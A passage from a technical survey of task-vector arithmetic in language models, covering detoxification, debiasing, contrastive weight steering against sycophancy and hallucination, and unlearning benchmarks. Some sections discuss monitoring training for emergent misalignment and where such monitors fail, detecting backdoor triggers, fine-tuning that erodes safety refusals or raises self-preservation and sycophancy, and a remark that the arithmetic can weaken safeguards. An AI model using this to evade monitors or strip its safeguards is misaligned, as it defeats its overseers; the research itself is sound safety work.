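Subtracting λ times the task vector must raise the loss by at least λ times the amount fine-tuning lowered it. If fine-tuning lowered the loss only a little, the guaranteed increase is also small, which fits the weaker results on such tasks. The guarantee doesn't hold for ordinary networks, and it is only approximate for linearized CLIP, because the model rescales its outputs before comparing them with the category names.

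Even this guarantee concerns how badly the model scores, not what it still knows. None of these theorems compares the edited model with one retrained without the target data. In an exactly linear model,

f(x; θ_pre − τ) = 2f(x; θ_pre) − f(x; θ_pre + τ)

so anyone with the base model could run both models on the same input and calculate the answer that the fully fine-tuned model would have given. The theory predicts a reversal of what fine-tuning taught. An edited model that scores well below chance, as CLIP did on handwritten digits, is consistent with that.

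## Reducing toxicity and social bias by subtraction

Subtraction can also change how a language model writes. The usual example is reducing toxicity, meaning insults, threats and other abuse. People want a model that isn't toxic at all, including in ways that a particular set of toxic examples doesn't cover, so a model retrained without those examples is the wrong standard. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of specific examples and "unlearning" for removing everything of the kind they represent, two aims that researchers often call by the same name. Detoxifying a model is unlearning in this sense, so the edited model has to be tested on new prompts.

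### The GPT-2 experiment

Ilharco and colleagues tried to make three sizes of GPT-2 less toxic, using the same procedure as for the image tasks. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over the comments that score above 0.8 in Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments with toxicity scores from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the resulting vector, using the largest λ (from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1) that kept perplexity on Wikipedia articles within 0.5 of the base model's. This limit replaced the 95% rule. To measure toxicity, they generated 1,000 continuations of the phrase "I don't care if this is controversial" and scored them with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier.

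| | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs, base model (%) | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 54.5 | 62.9 |
| Random vector | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Perplexity, base model | 16.4 | 18.5 | 25.2 |
| Perplexity, task vector subtracted | 16.9 | 18.9 | 25.3 |

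Gradient ascent reduced toxic outputs to zero at every model size, but it also raised perplexity above ten billion, so the models no longer produced coherent language.

With 1,000 outputs per model, some of these differences could be chance. GPT-2 Small produced 37 toxic outputs before the edit and 25 after it. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.037 × 0.963/1000 + 0.025 × 0.975/1000) ≈ 0.0077

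or 0.77 percentage points. The fall of 1.2 points is about 1.5 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would turn up about 12% of the time if the edit did nothing. The gap between the task vector and the random vector, 0.7 points, is smaller than one standard error. For the Small model, then, the experiment doesn't show that subtraction worked. The falls for Medium and Large are about 3.3 and 5.5 standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain.

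Ilharco and colleagues conclude that subtraction works better in larger models. The data support this reasonably well, since toxicity fell by 2.8 points more in the Large model than in the Small one, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. However, the Small model's perplexity rose by only 0.1, when a rise of 0.5 was allowed. Either the search reached its upper limit of λ = 1, or the next step would have raised perplexity by more than 0.5. If the search reached its limit, a larger λ might have reduced the Small model's toxicity further.

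Ilharco and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of fine-tuning on non-toxic text, using comments with toxicity scores below 0.2. GPT-2 Large then gave 1.8% toxic outputs with a perplexity of 17.2, both worse than with subtraction. The difference in toxicity is 18 outputs against 8 out of 1,000, or about two standard errors, so its statistical significance is borderline.

They also used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations, scored them with a different classifier, Perspective, and recorded the most toxic one. Toxicity again fell as λ increased, and in GPT-2 Large perplexity hardly changed. But they acknowledge significant room for improvement, especially on the 1,200 hardest prompts.

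Taking the worst of 25 outputs is a much stricter test than counting individual toxic outputs. If each output has a 4.8% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is 1 − 0.952²⁵, or 71%. At 0.8% per output, it is still 18%. A sixfold reduction per output therefore reduces the chance of seeing a toxic output in 25 tries only about fourfold. Harder prompts also start from a higher rate.

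### What else a toxic vector contains

Toxic comments are also ordinary English, so fine-tuning on them can improve a model's general command of language as well as make it abusive. Subtracting the vector reverses both changes. In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) measured the loss of language ability on OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. At λ = 0.6, plain subtraction cut the share of toxic outputs from 15.5% to 1.0% but raised perplexity from 12.5 to 16.6, eight times the maximum increase set for the GPT-2 experiment.

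Gao and colleagues attribute the damage to the vector's mixture of undesired and general knowledge. Their numbers only partly support this. Fine-tuning on toxic comments lowered OPT's perplexity from 12.52 to 12.42, so the vector carried a little general skill. Reversing that gain would have raised perplexity by less than 0.1, but subtraction raised it by 4.1. Most of the damage probably comes from the curvature of the loss in the direction opposite to fine-tuning, where no training has kept the model fluent. Under either explanation, subtracting only the changes responsible for toxicity should help.

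### Adapters and extraction

One way to restrict a vector is to store it as a LoRA adapter, which limits each layer's change to a few directions. In the GPT-2 Large experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues subtracted such an adapter and toxic outputs fell from 5.8% to 0.1%. But adapters alone don't prevent damage to the model. Gao and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments, including the one in which plain subtraction raised perplexity by a third.

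Hu and colleagues (2023) proposed extracting the part that a harmful vector shares with a harmless one, and subtracting only what remains. A simple version uses a second vector, τ_clean, from fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, and removes the component of τ_toxic that points in the same direction:

τ_rest = τ_toxic − (τ_toxic·τ_clean / ‖τ_clean‖²) τ_clean

Suppose one weight affects fluency and another affects rudeness. If τ_clean = (0.4, 0) and τ_toxic = (0.3, 0.5), the part of τ_toxic shared with τ_clean is (0.3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0.5). Subtracting the remainder changes only rudeness.

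This projection works less well if the clean comments also teach politeness. With τ_clean = (0.4, −0.2), the two vectors are nearly at right angles because the positive fluency term in their dot product almost cancels the negative rudeness term. The shared part is then only (0.04, −0.02), and the rest, (0.26, 0.52), still contains most of the fluency.

### Ethos

Gao and colleagues' method, Ethos, combines a clean vector with a filter based on the singular value decomposition, the same tool that TSV-Merge uses on added vectors. For toxicity, it works as follows:

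1. Fine-tune the base model on non-toxic comments to get τ_clean, and add this to the base weights.
2. Decompose each layer of the resulting model into pieces with input directions v_k and output directions u_k.
3. Fine-tune the original base model on toxic comments to get a change ΔW in each layer, and compute S = UᵀΔW V, where the columns of U and V are the output and input directions. Each entry of S measures how strongly the toxic fine-tune connects one input direction to one output direction.
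4. Set every entry of S below 3% of the largest one to zero, ignoring signs. The result is S̃.
5. Convert back with U S̃ Vᵀ, which gives a filtered vector τ̃_toxic. The edited model is θ_pre + τ_clean − λτ̃_toxic.

The filter is based on the assumption that small entries of S represent general knowledge, because a pre-trained model already has plenty of it and further training barely changes it. Large entries should then represent the toxic material that is new to the model. This is a guess, since a large entry shows only that training changed something a lot.

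These are the results for OPT-1.3B at λ = 0.6. An output counts as toxic if Detoxify scores it above 0.8.

| | Toxic outputs (%) | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.5 | 0.222 | 12.52 |
| Plain subtraction | 1.0 | 0.037 | 16.65 |
| Ethos without the filter | 1.0 | 0.020 | 12.68 |
| Ethos | 0.0 | 0.014 | 12.59 |

Ethos avoids nearly all the damage to fluency, mainly because it adds τ_clean. The filter contributes little, since the version without it still achieves 98% of the improvement in perplexity over plain subtraction. If τ_clean and τ_toxic contain the same shared change s, then τ_clean − 0.6τ_toxic contains 0.4s, while plain subtraction leaves −0.6s. The edited model therefore moves towards better comment-writing instead of away from it.

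Using λ = 0.6 for every method also puts plain subtraction at a disadvantage. Its perplexity rises sharply once λ exceeds 0.5, so the GPT-2 rule would have given a smaller value. The table also has no row for τ_clean alone, so it isn't clear how much of the detoxification comes from subtraction. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments had already removed more than half of GPT-2 Large's toxic outputs.

### Stereotypes

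To reduce social bias, Gao and colleagues followed the same procedure but fine-tuned GPT-2 on stereotyped sentences instead of toxic comments. The sentences came from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of contrasting sentence pairs about social groups, and they used its anti-stereotyped sentences for the clean vector. They tested the edited models on another benchmark, StereoSet, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to one that contradicts the stereotype. They report that Ethos again did better than plain subtraction.

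λ has to be chosen differently for bias than for toxicity. Less toxicity is generally better, so it makes sense to subtract as much as fluency allows. An unbiased model should prefer the stereotyped sentence about half the time, so λ should be chosen to reach that rate. A larger λ would give the model the opposite prejudices.

Testing on StereoSet after training on CrowS-Pairs shows whether the edit works beyond the sentences used to make the vector. But both benchmarks compare prewritten sentences, so a model could score well on them and still write stereotyped stories or, when used as a classifier, make more mistakes about some groups than others.

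### Gaps between groups

Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues studied such mistakes in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025), but added vectors instead of subtracting them. In their main experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B to detect hate speech in about 6,900 short posts, each linked to a gender or racial group. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each group's posts and added the resulting vectors with one shared λ. For comparison, they fine-tuned a single model on all the posts.

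They used two measures of unfairness. Demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in the share of posts that the classifier flags. If it flags 40% of the posts linked to one group and 30% of those linked to another, the difference is 0.10. Equalized odds difference is the larger of two such gaps, one among posts that are actually hateful and one among posts that aren't. A classifier that flags nothing gets zero, the best possible score, on both measures, so they are informative only alongside accuracy.

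Adding vectors gave about the same accuracy as fine-tuning one model on everything. Averaged over the gender groups, both gaps shrank as λ rose above 0.3, and at higher values they were smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning. The results for individual groups are much less encouraging. Adding vectors was fairer than ordinary fine-tuning for five of seven gender groups but only three of eight racial groups, a total of 8 out of 15, which is about what chance would give.

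In another test, they added one group's vector to the model fine-tuned on all the posts. The vector for men reduced both average gaps, but accuracy for women stayed lower than for the other groups. The vector for Native Americans left accuracy unchanged and widened the gaps.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also derive a theoretical limit on the parity gap,

2L Σ_g |λ_g − 1| ‖τ_g‖

where L limits how fast the model's scores change with its weights, and λ_g and τ_g are the coefficient and vector for group g. They say that this explains why the gaps shrink as λ approaches 1. But the proof requires the coefficients to average 1, so with one shared λ it covers only λ = 1 and none of the smaller values they tested. It also assumes zero disparity in a model that averages the group vectors, then treats that model as the one obtained by adding them all at λ = 1. With seven groups, the sum moves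 the weights seven times as far as the average. The experiments are better evidence than the bound.

It is still unclear whether a lower StereoSet score also means smaller gaps between groups. Testing this would require subtracting a vector made from stereotyped text and then measuring a classifier's errors for each group. The hate-speech results give little reason to assume it does, since not every group improved even when the average gap shrank.

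### Detoxifying newer models

Work on newer models mostly removes toxic directions from the network instead of subtracting a fine-tune. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) first tested the older idea that toxicity resides in particular "toxic vectors", which feed-forward layers add to the network's activations in varying amounts. Cancelling the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the average toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3 0.6B. A harmless-looking vector can also promote swear words when a layer applies it with a negative sign, so removing the toxic vectors leaves other ways to produce toxic output.

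Their method, GLOSS, removes a set of directions from many layers at once:

1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and find the main directions in which each layer's outputs differ.
2. Score each direction by the share of bad words among the words it promotes most.
3. Keep the directions with unusually high scores and combine them into one small set of perpendicular directions v_1, …, v_r.
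4. Replace the output weights W of the feed-forward layers with (I − P)W, where P = Σ v_i v_iᵀ.

The last step deletes the part of each layer's output that lies along the toxic directions. If a layer outputs (3, 4) and the toxic direction is (0, 1), the new output is (3, 0). This projection removes the whole component whatever its size, so applying it again changes nothing, whereas subtracting a task vector shifts the weights by a chosen amount, which may be too little or too much. But projection also removes anything useful along those directions.

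The table gives average toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Self-examination prompts the model to check its own output, without changing its weights.

| | Base | DPO | Self-examination | GLOSS | Perplexity, base | Perplexity, GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.243 | 0.253 | 10.60 | 11.38 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.242 | 0.214 | 9.67 | 10.14 |
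| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.248 | 0.245 | 9.71 | 11.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.228 | 15.76 | 17.37 |

GLOSS roughly halves toxicity, while removing random directions barely changes it, so the choice of directions matters. But the scores cover only the first ten tokens of each continuation, and on three of the four models, perplexity rises by more than the 0.5 allowed in the GPT-2 experiment. Self-examination reduces toxicity almost as much with practically no change in perplexity, although anyone running the model can skip the check.

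In the same comparison, the measured reduction in toxicity depended on the set of prompts. On Qwen3 8B, DPO lowered toxicity by 13% on RealToxicityPrompts and by 39% on PolygloToxicityPrompts, although the same classifier scored both. ProFS, which removes toxic directions separately in each layer, lowered toxicity more than DPO on RealToxicityPrompts and slightly less on PolygloToxicityPrompts.

### Toxicity and dangerous knowledge

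A method that removes one kind of unwanted content may fail on another. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) compared removing toxicity with removing dangerous knowledge about biology and computer security, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. It started from RMU, which trains a model so that dangerous text pushes its activations towards a random direction, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. The paper's own version of this objective reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

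They then designed an objective specifically for toxicity. In each of nine layers, they trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the activations, which gave a toxicity direction for that layer. Further training made the activations on toxic text perpendicular to these directions. This reduced toxicity by 6–24%. Changing only one or two layers had little effect.

Atil and colleagues account for side effects by multiplying the share of non-toxic output by general knowledge, measured with MMLU and rescaled so that guessing scores zero. On this combined score, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.34 to 0.43, but the other three models gained only 0.02 to 0.03. The knowledge objective improved the corresponding score on three models, but Llama's fell from 0.29 to 0.00, which by their formula means its general knowledge dropped to about the level of guessing.

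Duan and colleagues describe toxicity as a set of directions that all layers share, while Atil and colleagues conclude that it differs from layer to layer. Their measurements conflict less than these descriptions suggest, since both found that directions were similar in some neighbouring layers and much less similar in distant ones. Duan and colleagues showed that adding a toxic direction from a middle layer makes early and late activations point to swear words. But they added it at 100 times its normal length, so the result may mostly reflect the added direction itself.

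Task vectors can be used without settling this, because fine-tuning produces a separate change for each layer. However, neither group tested task-vector subtraction, and the measurements of it above come from GPT-2 (2019) and OPT (2022). If toxicity and knowledge need different training objectives, the fall in GPT-2's toxicity is also only weak evidence that subtraction can make a model forget facts.

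## Isolating a behaviour by subtracting two opposed fine-tunes

A task vector made from toxic comments also contains whatever else the model learns from those comments. One way to remove these other changes is to fine-tune a second copy of the model on the opposite behaviour and subtract one copy's weights from the other's. Fierro and Roger proposed this method, contrastive weight steering, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025).

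### How the shared part cancels

Take sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and flattering them at the expense of the truth. Collect a flattering answer and a candid answer to each of the same questions, fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, and call the two task vectors τ₊ and τ₋. The contrastive direction is

τ_b = τ₊ − τ₋ = θ₊ − θ₋

The base weights cancel in the subtraction. Adding kτ_b to a model should make it more sycophantic, and subtracting kτ_b should make it less so. Suppose a model has three weights, each of which affects only one thing.

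| Weight | τ₊ (flattering) | τ₋ (candid) | τ₊ − τ₋ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the topic | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Agreement with the user | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

Subtracting τ₊ alone would also shorten the answers and damage the model's knowledge of the topic, while subtracting the contrast changes only agreement. But if the flattering answers were longer than the candid ones, some of the length change would remain. The two sets should therefore match in everything except the behaviour. Ethos similarly adds a clean vector and subtracts a toxic one, but its clean and toxic comments aren't answers to the same prompts.

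Even with matched data, the cancellation is exact only for a single training step. Let g_s be the average of the two fine-tunes' gradients at the base model and g_b half their difference, with H_s and H_b describing in the same way how the gradients vary with the weights. After K small steps, the expansion used earlier gives

τ₊ − τ₋ ≈ −2Kηg_b + K(K−1)η²(H_s g_b + H_b g_s)

The shared gradient g_s is absent from the first term but appears in the second. The second term grows faster with K, which is a reason to keep both fine-tunes short.

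The change that two opposed fine-tunes share can be large. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models on 24 traits, one at a time, with 50 example answers for each, and measured how each run changed the other traits. Much of the change didn't depend on which trait they trained. On a standardised scale, the average run made Qwen3.5-9B more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.56) and less caring towards the user (−0.99). Training on neutral data moved both traits in the same directions, but less. Subtracting a single task vector probably reverses this drift too, so a model may become safer without losing the trait the vector was meant to isolate. Subtracting one opposed fine-tune from the other removes the drift to the extent that both drift alike.

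Subtracting two opposed fine-tunes doesn't remove traits that change along with the behaviour. Hunter and colleagues found that training models to claim sentience raised their tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10. If training them to deny sentience lowers that tendency, the contrastive direction contains both traits.

### Contrastive directions and activation steering

The main alternative, activation steering, leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the hidden states as the network runs. Fierro and Roger report that weight directions often carried over to new situations better than activation steering did, before general ability suffered. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, offer an independent comparison, although they were promoting a rival method.

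They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three traits: evil, hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy. To get training data, they had each model answer 20 questions under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and used another language model to filter the answers. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters on the two sets of answers for at most 100 steps. They then prompted the edited models to show the trait, and the judge scored the answers from 0 to 100, where lower is better. The last two columns give accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

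| | No edit | Activation steering | Single task vector | Contrastive direction | GSM8K, no edit | GSM8K, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 74.6 |
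| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 78.5 | 80.4 |

The contrastive direction suppressed the trait more than steering or a single task vector in all six cases, but in two of them it also destroyed the model's ability to solve mathematics problems. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell much less. In the case where Llama's score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, fell to 0.3%, its MMLU score fell from 68.3% to 64.2%. One possible reason is that a model pushed too far from inventing facts may decline to answer, which fails every written problem but leaves multiple-choice scores mostly intact.

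The choice of coefficient may partly explain the two collapses. Perin and colleagues chose the coefficient that strengthened each trait most while the text stayed coherent, then reversed its sign for suppression. They didn't tune it to preserve ability, as the 95% rule requires, so a smaller coefficient might have prevented the collapses. The same applies to the other methods. Activation steering was also at a disadvantage because it acted on only one layer, while the fine-tunes changed all of them.

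Combining the three contrastive directions caused more interference, and Llama's GSM8K score was 1.5% with all three. In Qwen, subtracting both the evil and sycophancy directions gave a sycophancy score of 30.1, compared with 5.8 when only the sycophancy direction was subtracted. Changing a model's character doesn't always damage its mathematical ability, though. *Personality Vector* (2025) finds that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on personality traits hardly changed its hidden states on GSM8K problems.

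The benchmark's questions are also close to those that produced the training data, so low scores on it are weak evidence of generalisation. Perin and colleagues tested their own weight edit more widely. It lowered Llama's sycophancy score on the benchmark from 92.1 to 14.6. On separate tests of whether the model sides with the user's stated opinions, the rate fell only from 95.3% to 92.1% for questions about language research, from 91.2% to 88.2% for philosophy and from 83.5% to 75.3% for politics. The tests measure different things, but the large drop on the benchmark and the small drops on the others suggest that the edit didn't remove sycophancy in general.

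### A weight change as an activation change

The two kinds of steering are closely related. A linear layer with weights W turns its input h into Wh. If an edit adds λΔW to the weights, the output becomes

(W + λΔW)h = Wh + λΔWh

The edit shifts the activations by λΔWh, which depends on the input, whereas activation steering adds the same vector every time. Suppose ΔW = upᵀ, so the shift is λ(p·h)u. If p·h is 2 for half the inputs and 0 for the rest, the average shift at λ = 1 is u. Steering with u would shift the activations half as much as the edit does on the first group of inputs, and would also shift them on the second group, where the edit has no effect.

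In a deep network, changes in early layers also alter the inputs to later ones. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, deal with this by expanding a hidden state in the coefficient λ:

h(x; θ_pre + λτ) = h(x; θ_pre) + λ ∂h/∂λ + r(λ), with ‖r(λ)‖ ≤ ½Mλ²

The derivative is taken at λ = 0, and M limits how sharply the hidden state can curve as λ grows. Averaging the derivative over many prompts gives an ordinary steering vector, the constant vector with the smallest squared error. This conversion loses accuracy because the error from ignoring curvature grows with the square of λ, and because the right shift for one prompt may differ from the average.

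Adding a contrastive direction to a model's weights shifts its hidden states, to first order, by roughly the difference between the two fine-tuned models' hidden states on the same input. Averaging this difference over inputs closely resembles the usual way to make a steering vector, which is to subtract the mean activations under prompts that suppress a behaviour from those under prompts that encourage it.

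Kunda and colleagues trained adapters for three writing habits: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They converted the adapters to steering vectors and applied these, alone and in combination, at one layer of three small models. On average, 42.6% of the outputs showed a requested habit, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method. Nearly all of that advantage came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B (55.4% against 25.4%); it was at most 1.5 points on the other two models. Adding the adapters' weight changes directly, at every layer, gave 78.2%. It isn't clear from this comparison how much of the remaining gap comes from the steering-vector approximation and how much from using one layer.

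Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) work out the same relationship inside a feed-forward layer in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, and show where it stops holding. A transformer adds the layer's output F(x) to its input x. Changing the layer's weights alters F(x) but not x, while steering after the addition acts on x + F(x) as a whole, so each can produce functions that the other can't. They also trained small adapters that compute the shift from the current activations, and these came within 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average. Steering vectors may therefore fall short more because they are constant than because they act on activations.

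The translation also works in reverse. *Steer2Edit* (2026) and Perin and colleagues' method both turn steering vectors into weight changes of rank one, without any fine-tuning. Perin and colleagues use

ΔW = s qᵀ

where s is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and q combines the layer's main input directions with signs chosen so that a typical input moves towards s. In the suppression test above, this edit beat the contrastive direction in four of six cases and never cost more than 5.9 points on GSM8K. It also gave a better trade-off between trait and ability than steering at the same layer. On this benchmark, then, two opposed fine-tunes aren't necessary to get a good weight direction.

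### Monitoring training with a known bad direction

Fierro and Roger also suggest using a contrastive direction as an alarm. During fine-tuning, a developer would compute the cosine similarity between the weight change so far and a direction known to produce bad behaviour:

cos(θ_t − θ_pre, τ_bad)

A rising value could be an early sign of a problem that does not yet appear in any test. The target behaviour is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

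It is hard to decide what counts as a high value, because harmless training can also resemble the bad direction. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared the first training step on several datasets with the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. The cosine similarity was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for ordinary chat, compared with about 0.000003 for a random direction. An alarm based on these values would flag the chat data before the insecure code. Insecure code did score higher than the same code presented as teaching material in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, so a useful monitor would need a matched harmless run for comparison. A contrastive direction might do better, since it removes some of what all fine-tunes share, but Nadaf's reference direction was a gradient and the evidence comes from one model.

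Nadaf also found that blocking a set of misalignment directions in the activations throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, though the model then failed to learn the narrow task as well. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). Other weights may still produce activations in those directions, so a monitor that tracks one weight direction could miss the behaviour.

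*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a different kind of monitor, which needs no known bad direction. The method decomposes the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and its base, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each examined matrix. While the model runs, the monitor flags any input whose activations align unusually strongly or weakly with one of these directions. It caught 93–100% of backdoor trigger uses, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal inputs. However, it detects behaviour in a finished model, and someone still has to work out what a flagged direction does.

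### Adding safety back after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task can weaken its refusal of harmful requests even if the data is harmless. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) treats the fine-tuned weights as

θ_SFT = θ_aligned + τ_task − λδ_safe

where δ_safe is a safety vector, the difference between a model with safety training and the same model without it. Adding λδ_safe back should leave the aligned model plus the task. The same arithmetic can also weaken a model's safeguards.

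This assumes that fine-tuning removes safety along the same direction that safety training added it. Hunter and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that Qwen3.5-9B's average drift across 24 traits had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between its base and chat versions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to undo part of the chat training. But they measured behaviour, and models with quite different weights can behave alike.

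Adding one of the chat vectors described earlier to a Chinese-trained Llama 2 also led to far fewer unsafe answers to insulting prompts than ordinary fine-tuning did. But much of what chat vectors contain is unrelated to safety. *LSSF* (2026) tries to be more selective by adding back only a low-rank part of the safety vector. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) combines a weight edit that removes a harmful direction with activation steering towards safe answers.

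Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, show how hard it is to undo harmful fine-tuning without the original weights. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on racially stereotyped answers about photographs, which raised its misalignment score on unrelated image questions from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100. Further training on about 2,000 safe examples from another area lowered the score to 40.8. Activation steering lowered it from 70.7 to 50.4 at best, and only to 69.1 when applied at the same strength in a different layer.

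Their steering vector was the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, which is roughly what the first-order formula gives for the task vector. Subtracting the task vector would restore the original model and its score of 1.4, whereas applying the steering vector at one layer recovered only 29% of the loss. Subtracting the whole task vector would also erase anything useful the model learned from the same fine-tune, so a developer who wants to keep the new skill needs a separate estimate of the safety loss.

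## Making a language model forget particular texts and facts by subtraction

A removal request names particular material, such as a novel, a set of news articles or the facts about one person. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, and authors and newspapers have sued AI companies over copyright. Retraining the model without the material would satisfy the request, but it is too expensive for a large language model. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning research, defines unlearning as bringing the edited model's outputs as close as possible to those of this retrained model.

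After subtraction, the model should behave like one retrained without the novel. It fails if it still reproduces the novel, or if it answers questions about the novel worse than the retrained model, which can still guess. This is the hardest of the three operations called subtraction, because the model learned the material jointly with everything else.

### The reinforced model

The usual procedure starts from the model that has already learned the material, whose weights take the place of θ_pre.

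1. Train a copy further on the forget set until it overfits. This gives a reinforced model, θ_rein.
2. Take the difference, τ = θ_rein − θ_pre.
3. Subtract it from the original: θ_new = θ_pre − λτ.

The weakness is in step 1, because training on a text the model already knows doesn't repeat the training that taught it the text. With the ordinary next-word loss, each example pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. The push falls from 0.9 when p is 0.1 to 0.01 when p is 0.99. AdamW rescales small gradients, so the weights may still move a fair distance, but mostly in a direction that corrects the few tokens the model still gets wrong and makes it more confident about the rest.

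Let m be the unknown weight change that stored the text. Suppose τ is as long as m and their cosine similarity is 0.1. Subtracting τ once then undoes a tenth of m. Undoing all of m requires scaling τ by λ = 10, which also moves the model almost ten times the length of m in directions unrelated to storing the text. So if τ is poorly aligned with m, subtracting it either has little effect or badly damages the model.

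### TOFU and MUSE

Two benchmarks provide the retrained model needed for comparison. Each uses one model trained on some new material and a second trained without part of it, and measures how close an unlearning method can bring the first to the second.

For TOFU, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each, so no model could have learned about them in pre-training. The forget set covers 1%, 5% or 10% of these authors. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) explains that model utility combines scores on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. Here the distributions show how likely the edited and retrained models are to produce correct answers relative to wrong ones. A high p-value means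 that the test did not detect a difference between the two models.

That p-value also depends on the number of questions, which is 40 in the 1% forget set and 400 in the 10% set. At the usual 5% significance level, the test detects a gap of about 0.30 with 40 questions and about 0.10 with 400, so an edit with the same flaw can pass on the small set and fail on the large one. Maini and colleagues found that none of their baseline methods unlearned effectively.

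*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text and larger amounts of it, drawn from two collections. In News, the forget and retain sets are separate BBC articles published after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter series (1.1 million tokens) and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about it. The News model is Llama 2 7B and the Books model is ICLM 7B, whose pre-training data didn't contain the novels. For each collection, the researchers trained the original model on both sets and the retrained model on the retain set alone.

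They use four main measures:

- Verbatim recall: the model sees the start of a passage and continues it. The score is the overlap with the true continuation, from 0 to 100, counting words that appear in the same order.
- Questions on the forget set: GPT-4 wrote questions whose answers appear word for word in the text, and the score is again overlap.
- Privacy leakage: whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the forget set.
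- Questions on the retain set: the measure of retained ability.

The privacy measure needs a closer look because people misread its sign. A test scores how familiar each text looks to the model. AUC is then the chance that a random forget-set text looks less familiar than a random unseen one, so 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable. Leakage compares the edited model with the retrained one:

PrivLeak = (AUC_edited − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

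Lee and colleagues express this as a percentage. On News, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, so the score can range from −100% to about +113%. A score of −100% means that forget-set articles always look more familiar than unseen ones, so the model has forgotten too little. A large positive score means that the articles look suspiciously unfamiliar, which also reveals that someone removed them.

Both benchmarks are easier to interpret than a real request to forget. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) object that first fine-tuning a model on the material to be forgotten doesn't reflect a deployed model, where the facts are entangled with other knowledge. They also show that measured forgetting depends heavily on the form of the questions. In one test, they used NPO (negative preference optimization), a form of gradient ascent whose updates weaken as the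 model forgets, to remove a set of facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. After training on direct questions, the model still revealed 16% of the facts when asked directly, but 92% when the question gave the fact and asked for the event. A low score on MUSE's questions is therefore necessary for forgetting but not sufficient.

### Subtraction on MUSE

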